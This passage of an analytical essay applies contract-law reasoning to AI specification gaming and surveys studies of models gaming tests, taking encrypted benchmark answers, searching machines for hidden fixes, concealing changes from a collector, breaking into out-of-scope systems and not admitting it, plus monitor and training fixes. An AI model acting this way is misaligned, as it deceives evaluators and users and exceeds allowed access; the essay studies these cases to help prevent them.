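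One of Quoine's defenses was mistake, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. By four votes to one, it chose the programmer's. B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The majority asked whether he had written it knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that mistake.

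The trial judge had found that Boonen had not. The judge found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect his firm if something unexpected happened, thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely, and had already lowered that price from 50 bitcoin to 10. The majority accepted these findings. It also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades. Their mistake was like that of the trainer who was wrong about the oats.

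The majority treated Boonen's knowledge as relevant up to the time of the trades, even after he had finished programming. If he had learned of the fault before the trades and left the software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted against him.

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 had sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to show what Boonen knew before the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought it the most revealing document in the case. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and the email showed this. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and parties who use them have not agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction. He also objected that the trial judge's approach required Boonen to know in advance that every possible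 trade at the fallback price would be a mistake.

### From programmers to language models

The majority's method works when somebody has chosen the response. Boonen chose the number 10, and a court could ask him why, but nobody at OpenAI chose to have o4-mini comment out the assertion in CAISI's bug-fixing task. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Cheong and Zou complain that the appeal court avoided the harder question of systems that develop responses independent of their initial programming.

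Determinism is probably not the important difference. In principle, a developer could make a language model always give the same answer to the same prompt and still have no idea what it would do with a particular bug report.

The majority's test, applied literally to language models, would excuse almost every shortcut, because the developer seldom intends the model to exploit anyone. The developer may well know that its models sometimes game tests, and the Singapore Court of Appeal said that programmers need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. That knowledge is relevant to how the developer should train and describe the model, but it doesn't show whether the model knew, on this occasion, that the requester wanted something else.

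The majority's rule about timing also works well for operators. If a travel company discovers that its booking agent is upgrading customers, changing their flights and downgrading them again, and it leaves the agent running, it can't claim it didn't know.

Mance's test is the better starting point for judging the model's own conduct. B2C2's software received only a list of orders, so Mance had to imagine a trader who knew more. A language model has usually read the instructions, the policy and the error messages before it acts, so we can ask what a reasonable reader of that material would have realized at the time. This applies the objective standard from step one to the requester's wishes.

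Singapore's judges also infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, and they treat deliberately ignoring an obvious fact as knowing it. An agent that writes "the policy file probably forbids this" and then doesn't open the file has no better excuse than an agent that read the ban.

None of this makes the model legally responsible, since it is not a legal person. But people and businesses can be liable under English law for harm linked to the use of AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' description of a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement. According to another firm, Wiggin, England's Law Commission has pointed to possible "liability gaps", in which nobody is liable for what an AI system does, and to the difficulty of proving the knowledge that many legal claims require. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated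 Contracting*, a template for national legislation. The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems and has separate articles on attributing a system's actions and on unexpected actions.

### The boat and the hackers

Some AI systems know nothing about what the requester wants, so there is no such knowledge to assess. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect success in the race. But the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the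 program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The boat's route was a poor way to win a race. But calling the program willful would be silly, because it learned from the score, which contained no information about why people hold races. The useful response was to change what the program learned from, and OpenAI suggested human demonstrations, human feedback and experience of many similar games.

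A language model trained on millions of descriptions of races can explain what a race is for. For instance, when METR asked, o3 answered that its plan for the graphics program did not follow the user's intention. But a model's answers and written reasoning may not reveal what it knew.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that this often fails. AISI gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string, called a flag, inside a simulated computer system. Each exercise has rules and a defined scope, and AISI counts going outside them to reach the flag as cheating, even if the model did not intend to deceive.

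The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the results for five models, with 475 runs each:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines that were not the target, and some probed the evaluation software for the flag. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI used another language model to search the transcripts for cheating attempts. This method may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones.

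As noted in step one, when AISI asked the models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time. They also did not consistently admit it, and their reasoning often did not mention it. Claude Opus 4.7 determines how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before a cheating action. In other runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it.

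### Why stated intent can't be the test

A rule that counted a violation as knowing only if the model stated that it knew would miss many of these cases. It would also be unequal, since a model that writes little before acting would look more innocent than one that reasons at length. Training on such a rule might teach models to stop mentioning their doubts. METR saw the same risk in penalizing models whenever a monitor catches them.

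Stated intent is still evidence. If a model identifies a step as cheating in its reasoning and then takes it, that is strong evidence that it knew, but silence is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose that models that know they are cheating mention it in four runs out of ten, and models that don't know never mention it. An investigator who starts with a 50 percent chance that the model knew, and then finds no mention, should lower that chance only to 37.5 percent (0.30 out of 0.80).

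A model's later explanation is weaker evidence than what it wrote at the time. The model may produce a plausible account only when asked, and the wording of the question may affect that account. Even if the model sincerely thought a forbidden action was allowed, that belief should not change the verdict, as with Ivey, and should only soften the response.

An investigator usually learns more from what the system had read and what it did. If the rule was in its instructions, the action plainly broke it, and the final report left the action out, the investigator can reasonably infer that the system knew, even without a confession. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whether anyone can open the "black box" of such a system to see what it "knew", and how the law should decide if nobody can. Courts cannot see inside people's heads either, and they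 routinely infer knowledge from circumstances.

### Asking first

A system in doubt can avoid most of these problems by asking. If Hartog had written back "Do you mean per pound?", he would have learned the real price and avoided a lawsuit. Asking before acting lets the requester choose. If the system has already acted, disclosure at least lets them reject or repair the work, but disclosure alone doesn't turn a violation into compliance. A seller who delivers rotten peas hasn't filled the order, even if he admits they are rotten.

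Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether coding agents would report faulty tests if given a way to do so. She gave eight models from five companies nine programming problems whose tests rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Some agents got only a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, some got only a written policy against editing the test files and hardcoding answers (returning a stored answer without computing it), and others got both or neither. Each model tried each problem five times under each arrangement.

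| What the agents had | Runs with reward hacking | Rate | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 of 360 | 23.6% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 54 of 360 | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 35 of 360 | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 19 of 360 | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking. The exceptions were two Gemini models, one of which, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often than at baseline when it had only the tool or only the policy. Agents solved about as many problems with both measures (52.5 percent) as with neither (50.6 percent), so they did not seem to be reporting faults as a way of giving up.

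In another 360 runs, a brief instruction against reward hacking replaced the tool and the policy, and the rate fell only to 16.9 percent. METR had also found that one-line warnings barely affected o3. The policy may have worked better because it named the forbidden acts, which left an agent less room to decide that its plan didn't count as reward hacking.

The experiment also shows that agents often notice a fault without disclosing it. Agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of the 1,800 runs, but mentioned one in their final answers in only 213, although they could always have done so. Of the 154 reports they filed with the tool, 153 identified the real defect, and only two came from runs that also involved hacking.

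Gomez acknowledges that the prompt for agents with the tool described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests", so part of the improvement may come from that advice rather than the tool. The results also rest on only nine problems, all of one kind. She had screened out six other models because they hacked too rarely at baseline to be useful, so the rates describe models already prone to hacking. She counted any edit to a test file as hacking, including 70 runs in which the agent also submitted a correct solution. Under step four, some edits of that kind would be excusable in an ordinary project, but not here, because the policy banned them.

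Even so, the results suggest that requesters should say whom to tell when a task looks broken. Gomez describes an OpenAI security test in which agents were given tasks that were impossible as configured and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents already had the correct flag but wrongly believed the grader would check how they had obtained it, so they continued the intrusion for days. Someone who knew how the grader worked could have corrected that belief in one sentence.

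### Acceptance with knowledge

If the requester hears about a departure from the request and agrees to it, the dispute normally ends. Lawyers call this waiver, which means voluntarily giving up a known right. Suppose the agent that sped up the monthly sales report writes, "I stored a copy of the report, so corrections to old orders will appear the next morning", and the finance manager replies, "Fine." She can't complain a month later about the delay, even if her original request called for live figures.

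A requester can waive a requirement only if she knows what she is giving up. Kent's architect had overlooked the brand, so his silence could hardly show that Kent had knowingly given up Reading pipe. Likewise, a manager who approves a summary saying "all tests pass" has not accepted the deletion of three tests, even if the agent recorded the deletion on line 4,000 of a log. The agent has to disclose the departure and its practical effect somewhere the requester will read it.

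The person who agrees to a shortcut must also have the authority to waive the requirement. A programmer, for example, may be unable to waive a company-wide security rule. One waiver shouldn't become standing permission. If the manager accepts day-old figures in the sales report, the agent still has to ask before it uses them for warehouse stock. But if she has approved the same shortcut ten times without comment, a reasonable reader would take it as part of how she wants the work done.

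Accepting flawed work doesn't always forfeit the right to a remedy. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer who knowingly accepts defective goods generally can't return them for that defect later, but may still claim compensation after giving the seller timely notice. Similarly, a requester with a deadline tonight can keep an imperfect draft and ask for the missing part tomorrow, and it's wise to mention this when accepting the draft.

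### When asking costs too much

An agent that asked about everything would be useless. The manager wanted a faster report without having to answer thirty questions about how to produce it. People who get that many questions start approving without reading, so their approval no longer shows that they knew what they were accepting.

A rough rule is to ask when

chance that the requester objects × loss if the agent goes ahead > cost of asking

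Suppose a question takes $5 of the manager's time. If there is a 2 percent chance that she would object to a cache, and removing it would cost $50, the expected loss is $1, so the agent should build the cache and mention it in its report. If there is the same chance that she would object to deleting seven years of orders, and reconstructing them would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000, so the agent should ask. These figures are invented, and an agent's own estimates will often be wrong. But the loss can vary by a factor of thousands, while a question usually takes a few minutes, so even a poor estimate of the loss will often be enough to show whether to ask.

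The rule doesn't permit an agent to ignore a limit it already knows about. The agent may weigh the burden of asking against the expected loss only when it is really unsure what the manager wants. If she has banned caches, it can't build one just because asking would be the greater burden. Gomez found no significant increase in the agents' own costs when they had both the tool and the policy, but she did not measure the time people would spend reading and answering reports.

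Sometimes nobody is available to ask, or the decision can't wait. Quoine's customers were absent when the trades went through, and the software on both sides was built to act without consulting anyone. Designers of such systems have to agree in advance when the system should stop. B2C2 could have had its software pause when there were too few orders to set a sensible price, but the firm would have given up the continuous operation that Boonen wanted. A coding agent working overnight has more options. It can take the step that is easier to undo, such as archiving old orders instead of deleting them, finish the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, and put the question at the top of its morning report.

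## The six steps applied to disputed cases

Most of the examples so far illustrated one step. Each of the four cases below needs all six, because people who know the facts can still disagree about the result.

### Repairs that somebody has already written

Many evaluations of coding agents use old bugs. The evaluator copies a public software project as it stood just before a known repair, gives the agent the bug report, and runs hidden tests on the agent's proposed fix. Because the real repair already exists, an agent can look for it instead of working it out. This is sometimes easy, because most projects store their past versions in a system called Git, and a carelessly prepared copy may also contain later versions that include the repair.

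*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) closed these routes and recorded which ones agents tried anyway. Nine models attempted 20 tasks from three large projects (the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM), three times each. The history contained no later versions, the network was off, and agents could read files but not change them. The repair wasn't there, so the study measured attempts to find it.

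Gui counted three kinds of attempt. The mildest was looking for versions later than the starting point. The next was reading Git's internal storage for versions that no longer appear in the ordinary history. The most serious was searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. At least one of the eight main models made such an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to do so on harder tasks.

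On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made an attempt on nine and Kimi K2.7 Code on one, where it only looked through installed packages. Gui considers that ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a faulty build. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui reports separately as a baseline, did the same on that task and made no other attempts.

Gui's tables merge each model's three runs, so they show where a model made an attempt but not how often. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) counted individual runs of three open models on two other sets of tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models tried to retrieve or reproduce an existing repair in 55.5 to 91.0 percent of runs, depending on the model, the tasks and whether network access was on.

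The first two steps don't settle this case. The request, "fix the memory leak," leaves open where the fix may come from, and its purpose depends on who is asking. A maintainer wants the leak gone and would be pleased with a repair that other programmers have already reviewed, but an evaluator wants to find out whether the agent can repair leaks.

Step three decides this case. If a bystander asked whether the agent must ignore an existing fix, the maintainer would say "of course not", but the evaluator, or anyone who knew they were taking a test, would say "of course". An agent with good reason to think it is in a test therefore has a duty to do its own work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had such a reason in one run, since it described the situation in its reasoning as "a benchmark setup", but it kept searching for the fix. An agent that has seen no sign of a test may reasonably look through a project's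 history for an existing fix.

Searching the whole computer is different because it breaks an unstated limit for both kinds of requester. Nobody who asks for a bug fix expects the agent to look through their home directory, other projects or credentials. Gui points out that the same commands would reach all of these on a programmer's own machine.

The later steps support this verdict. Under step four, looking for information that must stay hidden for a test to work counts as interference. The shortfall in step five again depends on who the requester is. In up to 72.1 percent of the runs that Ludwig and colleagues examined, the model found a usable shortcut and its solution passed the tests. A maintainer might have lost nothing in those runs, but an evaluator learned little about the model's skill. On step six, some agents evidently knew they were in a test, and others may not have.

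Searching for the repair in a known test is a specification violation, while searching a project's own history during an ordinary job is a legitimate shortcut. The main objection is that nobody had told the agents to find their own solutions. Ludwig and colleagues also ran the tasks with an added instruction that required original work and named the forbidden sources, and attempts fell to between 0.9 and 14.2 percent of runs. The drop doesn't show whether the models had misunderstood what the evaluators wanted or had understood and stopped only once the rule was stated. It does show that evaluators could have prevented most attempts with a short paragraph, which is a reason to be lenient about runs without one.

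### Claude and the BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that test how well a model can find obscure information on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that on two of them, after hundreds of unsuccessful searches, Claude began to suspect that its question came from a test. It worked out which test, found the stored answers online and decrypted them. It checked one answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, and submitted the other directly. It tried the same thing on 16 more questions but ran into technical obstacles.

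Anthropic declined to treat this as a security problem because nobody had restricted the model's search. The Decoder sums up the company's position as "Not an alignment failure, but a clear warning sign". Anthropic also acknowledged that the episode raises concerns about how far a model might go to finish a long, difficult task. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the behavior more harshly, as undermining the integrity of AI evaluation.

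The model was asked to answer a question using the web, and the answers were on the web. Anthropic's reason amounts to a literal reading, under which the model may do anything that no stated limit forbids. That is a fair reading of the express terms, but step three adds an implied term that the answer sheet is off limits, because both an evaluator and a candidate would say "of course" if a bystander suggested it.

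Step four decides this case. A BrowseComp score is informative only if the answers stay hidden and the model has to search for them. The publishers had encrypted the answers, and although anyone could find the means to decrypt them, it was clear from the encryption that they were not meant for people taking the test. The shortfall is therefore complete, because the evaluator doesn't learn how well Claude can search. Claude also can't claim ignorance under step six, because it had identified the test before it took the answers.

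The verdict is a specification violation, but Anthropic's reason still affects how serious it was. A model that uses a method nobody prohibited is less worrying than one that defies an instruction.

One objection to this verdict is that most people who use a research agent want a correct answer and don't care where it comes from. A historian who asked the same question would be satisfied with an answer from a published data file, and annoyed if the agent had found it and withheld it. This objection would succeed if Claude had come across the answer during an ordinary search. It is much weaker here, because Claude stopped researching the question and searched for the test it came from.

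Anthropic later corrected its published scores. For the version in which several copies of the model worked together, an improved detector flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got 8 right. Losing three answers out of 1,266 lowered the score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly detected cases as wrong without rerunning them.

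Running the problems again was fairer than marking all 11 wrong. If Anthropic had marked them wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points, mostly because of questions the model could answer honestly. Under each of METR's three ways of counting cheating runs, the evaluator has to guess whether the model could have succeeded honestly.

### Faster programs that do less work

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In the benchmark KernelBench, a model has to write a faster version of a calculation coded in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of seven models on the benchmark's 250 problems.

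Three of the problems turned out to have an output that never changes. One of them, near the end of its calculation, replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero, so it can only output zeros. GPT-5.5 identified the constant output in all three problems and returned zeros without calculating anything. For the problem that replaces positive and then negative numbers, its solution was 235 times as fast as the original.

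The task was to make a program faster without changing its output. GPT-5.5's version gives the right output for every possible input, so it satisfies the wording on both a literal and a purposive reading, which makes step two decisive. No implied term requires a program to do work that can't affect its result, and compilers routinely delete such work. The timer was accurate, and a user would lose nothing. Step six adds only that an agent should mention what it found, because someone who wrote a long calculation that always gives zero has probably made a mistake.

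Returning zeros was therefore a legitimate shortcut, even though KernelBench exists to measure skill at writing kernels and GPT-5.5 avoided writing one. Zhang and colleagues were right to remove the three problems, because the huge speedups reflected only an analysis of the specification. But an invalid measurement is not the same as a violation, as step one explained. Zhang and colleagues themselves blame the benchmark's specifications, not the model's programs.

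GPT-5.5 used a superficially similar trick on a problem called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. All the test inputs were positive. If an input had the same dimensions as the test data, the model's program returned it unchanged, which was 374 times as fast as the original. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the signs of the inputs, the program gave wrong answers. The shortcut fails at step two because a program that returns negative numbers unchanged doesn't compute ReLU. GPT-5.5 had also included a correct version for inputs of other sizes, which suggests that the model knew what the function was supposed to do.

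Caching is harder to judge. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, describes agents that calculated a result once during the correctness check, saved it, and returned the saved copy while the timer was running. The cached sales report in step three was legitimate, so we need to explain why this cache isn't.

The difference is why the program runs more than once. A manager who opens last month's report five times wants the same report each time, so a stored copy saves work. A benchmark repeats a calculation to get a reliable time, and each repetition stands for a job with new data. With a cache, the timer measured the time taken to look up an old result, which is interference under step four and decides the case.

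The other steps lead to the same conclusion. The program arguably satisfies the literal words, since it returned the right output sooner, but an implied term requires it to work on new data. Some of the caches described in *SOL-ExecBench* identified an input by its location in memory, so they would return the old answer if new data arrived at the same location. The program also fails to deliver the promised speed, because a user with new data would have to wait for the full calculation. An agent that saves its output in one phase of a test and replays it in the next has presumably noticed how the test works.

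The strongest objection to this verdict is that reusing earlier results is a standard way to speed up programs, and a request for speed does not rule it out. The objection would succeed if the customer's data often repeated and the cache checked that new data matched the old. An agent that expects repetition should state that assumption when it delivers the program.

### The runs that OWE-Bench did not count

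*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 runs in all. The models could practice on sample cases, but a separate program scored their finished work on cases they never saw.

Language models then checked every run for cheating, and people checked each finding that counted. Under the audit's rule, a run contains an exploit attempt only if the agent acted and "the commands themselves show its purpose". The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models reveal very different amounts of it. Attempts still count if they failed or the agent later undid them. The audit found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3 percent.

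The rules allowed agents to reuse public methods and code and search a copy of the web from October 1, 2026. Agents had to build with the tools and files provided and could not download packages, code, data or models.

Cole and colleagues left 11 borderline runs out of the count. Their two examples are running practice measurements through an edited copy of a checking program and briefly editing a local build script.

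The request was for work that would perform well on unseen cases. On an ordinary reading, this allows an agent to adapt its own tools. An implied term puts the official check off limits, but the parties would be puzzled if a bystander suggested that agents must never modify a private copy, since programmers often do this to get more detailed error messages. Step four decides the case. The official program used its own untouched copy of the checking code, so the edit could not affect the score, and it did not make the finished work worse. The agent's purpose remains unclear. It may have wanted a faster check or to make its work look better than it was.

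The right verdict is to accept these runs, because nobody has shown a violation. But step four also treated attempted interference as a breach, even when it can't succeed. If the agent believed that its edited copy would produce the final score, it attempted interference, and only the evaluators' precautions kept the attempt from working.

The audit did count a run in which a model called Inkling edited the program that collects an agent's changes, to conceal changes outside the permitted files, and then undid the edit. Inkling gained nothing, but concealing changes from the collector has no innocent explanation, whereas editing a private checker has several. The audit's rule will miss some agents that meant to cheat, which seems acceptable because it avoids convicting others on suspicion. An agent that reports a score from an edited checker without mentioning the edit can still be faulted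 for that, and Cole and colleagues record false claims of success separately.

The limit on reuse was harder to apply. One task asked for a program that converts unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models of machine parts. In ten runs, agents submitted programs that looked up the name of the part family and returned geometry copied from the public worked examples. Cole and colleagues counted these runs but call them the least clear-cut kind, and without them the total falls from 38 to 28. Counting them was correct because permission to reuse public code covers the tools for building a converter, and a program that returns a stored part doesn't convert the drawing.

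### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the caching and constant-output cases separate rows. Bold type marks the step that decided each case.

| Case | 1. Request | 2. Words | 3. Unstated terms | 4. Grader | 5. Shortfall | 6. Knowledge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an existing repair | Fix the bug | Open | **In a test, do your own work** | In a test, sought hidden answers | Depends on the requester | Some agents recognized the test | Violation in a known test; otherwise legitimate within the project |
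| BrowseComp answers | Answer using the web | No stated limit | Leave the answer sheet alone | **Took answers that had to stay hidden** | Total for an evaluator | Identified the test first | Violation |
| Constant output | Same output, faster | **Right for every input** | No duty to do useless work | Accurate timer | None | Should report the constant | Legitimate |
| Cached output | Same output, faster | Arguably satisfied | Must work on new data | **Timer measured a lookup** | Speed missing on new data | Probably noticed the test's routine | Violation |
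| Edited copy of a checker | Work that succeeds on unseen cases | No clear breach | Leave the official check alone | **Official check unaffected** | None from the edit | Purpose unclear | Accept |

### How often judges agree

The percentage of runs on which two judges agree can be misleading when violations are rare, because judges who clear almost everything will usually agree by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

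kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict.

Zhang and colleagues' audit shows how much difference this makes. After tightening the tests, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to judge the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both judges flagged 6, Claude alone flagged 8, GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, and neither flagged the other 405. The judges therefore agreed on 411 kernels, or 91 percent. But Claude flagged only 14 in total and GPT-5.5 only 40, so chance alone would produce about 89 percent agreement, and kappa is about 0.18. A manual review then cleared two of the six kernels that both judges had flagged.

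Judges agree more when violations are common or obvious. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that two model judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. On the task that needed the most judgment, kappa fell to 0.52 because the judges set different thresholds for what counted as noise. People also labeled some runs, mostly difficult ones, and each model judge matched them in 19 of the 25 cases with clear labels.

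In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, agreement between a Gemini model and human judges ranged from a kappa of 0.85 for improper file reading to about zero for some other violations. The near-zero figures partly reflect how rare those violations were, but the disagreements were also concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, where a judge may lose track of what the agent has used.

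Ludwig and colleagues compared people's judgments with those of a panel of three model judges. They agreed about attempts 87.8 percent of the time and about successes 82.3 percent of the time. Agreement about attempts reached 95 percent under ordinary instructions with the network on, when most runs contained an obvious attempt. Under the instruction requiring original work, when attempts were rare, agreement ranged from 77 to 89 percent.

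Some disagreements come from differing definitions. Suppose an agent remembers the published repair from its training and types it in. Gui counts this as honest work because the agent already had the knowledge when the job began. Ludwig and colleagues count it as an exploit. Gui's view is better under an ordinary request, since people who hire an expert expect her to use what she remembers. But Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction that prohibits memorized solutions, and under that instruction the agent breaks an express term.

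Two careful judges can also disagree about a program they both fully understand. In one KernelBench problem, a program must multiply a long row of numbers and record the running product after each one. GPT-5.5's program stopped multiplying once the product reached zero and filled the rest of the row with zeros. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a genuine hack, because random test numbers below one quickly shrink the product to zero. Yet zero times any finite number is zero, so the shortcut gives the right output unless an infinite or invalid value appears later in the row. A judge who demands identical behavior on every input would reject the program, whereas one who asks what its users need might accept it with a warning.

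### What follows a verdict

A requester can accept a legitimate shortcut unchanged, but an evaluator can still drop the task that allowed it, as Zhang and colleagues did with the three zero-output problems.

Accepting work with a deduction suits small, innocent defects. Many of the kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from the original in rare cases, such as an input that contains the marker for an invalid number. Someone whose data never contain that marker could use such a kernel and deduct the cost of fixing how it handles the marker.

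Rejecting the work is appropriate when the defect removes the reason for the request, as with the cached timings and the ReLU program. It is also appropriate when the AI knowingly violated the specification and didn't disclose it, even if part of the work is usable. A second attempt should follow if the requester still needs the work or the measurement, as happened with the 11 BrowseComp problems.

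A requester may also rewrite the specification, however the completed work is judged. Changing a sentence or two is sometimes enough, as with the airline's policy. Zhang and colleagues found that four flagged kernels exploited details of the test setup, such as its dimensions or the range of its numbers. When the researchers removed those details from the prompt and asked for new kernels, all four shortcuts disappeared.

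New wording doesn't always work so well. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, gaming on the office task with the empty file fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. The same kind of permission helped less on coding problems with a faulty test. Prohibiting the specific exploit by name didn't eliminate gaming, though it reduced it for every model except one that had rarely gamed to begin with. Requesters outside a laboratory would probably benefit less, because they seldom know in advance which exploit to name.

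### Penalize the behavior or repair the environment

Developers who train a model can also penalize a violation whenever a judge detects one, or repair the training environment so that the violation no longer increases reward.

Penalties work only as well as the judge catches exploits. Suppose honest success and an undetected exploit each earn one point, while failure and a detected exploit earn nothing. On a task the model can solve honestly 60 percent of the time, cheating earns less on average than honest work if the judge catches more than 40 percent of exploits. On a task it can solve only 10 percent of the time, the judge has to catch more than 90 percent. Penalties are therefore weakest on the hardest tasks, where Gui saw the most attempts. A larger penalty lowers the detection rate needed, but it also punishes honest runs more severely when the judge mistakes them for exploits.

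In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding tasks with a loophole. Most runs that a simple monitor penalized still ended in hacking and did worse than runs without the loophole. However, better-designed monitors helped in two other settings.

A penalty also has to follow the terms of the particular task. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes the training of a coding model that learned to pass off the standard library's calculations as its own kernels. The developers first gave no reward to any program that left the work to the library. But some tasks allowed this, so the rule rejected valid solutions that were faster. The developers then applied the ban only to tasks whose definitions prohibit using the library this way. They gave detected exploits no reward, rather than a reduced one,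 because even a small reward would have encouraged the model to exploit.

Repairing the environment avoids most of these judgments. If the developer removes later versions from the project's history, an agent gains nothing by looking for them, and nobody has to decide why it looked. But the developer has to know about the loophole, and others may remain. Some violations can't be prevented this way. For example, Ludwig and colleagues note that no change to the environment can stop a model from reproducing code it remembers.

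Closing a leak may also come too late for a model that has already learned to exploit it. Gui thinks the models in *Coding or Cheating?* were trained in environments that leaked repairs, learned to search for them, and kept searching after the leak was closed. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because the study didn't examine how the models were trained.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that a habit can survive from one stage of training to the next. The researchers gave small models arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or cheat on by changing the puzzle or its test. Most of the models did not cheat when trained by trial and error alone. The researchers also tried training the models beforehand on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 percent of these had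 passed by cheating. With this earlier training, several of the models that had not cheated before began to, and one ended up cheating on 96 percent of the puzzles. Others, including Llama 3.1 8B, did not. Developers who repair an environment should therefore also check the examples they collected from it.

Recontextualization leaves the faulty reward unchanged. As *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* explains, the developer first has the model answer prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains it as though those answers had been responses to prompts that permitted misbehavior. If an answer earns a reward by exploiting a loophole, the model learns to exploit loopholes when permitted rather than without permission. The original prompts also make exploitation less common in the answers, so the model learns restraint even under permissive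 instructions.

In the reported experiments, training models to hold back even when they have permission kept them from learning to write special code for incorrect tests, overwrite the functions that evaluate them, flatter users, and pursue evaluation criteria at the expense of good answers. Models trained this way might also refuse shortcuts that the requester did authorize.

Repair is usually the best first choice for a known loophole because it doesn't depend on catching each violation. Penalties are more useful for violations that no repair can prevent, if the task's terms clearly prohibit them and the judge is reliable on tasks of that kind. Recontextualization is most attractive when developers suspect that a reward has faults they haven't found.

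## How well the contract doctrines fit AI systems

Judges developed the rules behind the six steps for two parties who each wanted something, agreed to an exchange, relied on each other's promises and could go to court if the exchange went wrong. An AI system carrying out a request is not in that position. A rule that depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for AI systems must be justified another way or dropped.

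### Which assumptions hold

The answer depends on the kind of request:

| Contract law presumes | A user's prompt | An operator's policy | A reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests on both sides | Only the user's | The operator's and the customers' | Only the designer's |
| Consent | The system may decline but can't bargain | Customers accept it when they buy | None |
| Payment | Goes to the vendor | Passes between people and companies | The "reward" adjusts the system |
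| Reliance | The user relies on the work | Operator and customers rely on the terms | The designer relies on the trained behavior |
| A court afterwards | Rarely | Possible | None |

Contract doctrines fit an operator's policy best because there are people on both sides of it. An airline's customers rely on its rules when they buy tickets, and they can sue. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, describes a Canadian tribunal's decision that an airline was liable for information its chatbot made up and gave to customers. The law needs little adjustment for such a dispute because the AI system is only how the airline communicated.

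Contract doctrines fit a prompt less well. The user relies on the work and may have paid for it, but the system has no stake in the exchange. *Law Informs Code* (Nay 2023) presents this as an advantage. It proposes treating the goal a person gives an AI system as a contract, even though the system lacks the mental states the law usually expects of a party. People negotiating a contract hide their preferences for fear of being exploited, and later they calculate whether breaking it would benefit them more than keeping it. Nay argues that both problems disappear when one side has no strategy of its own.

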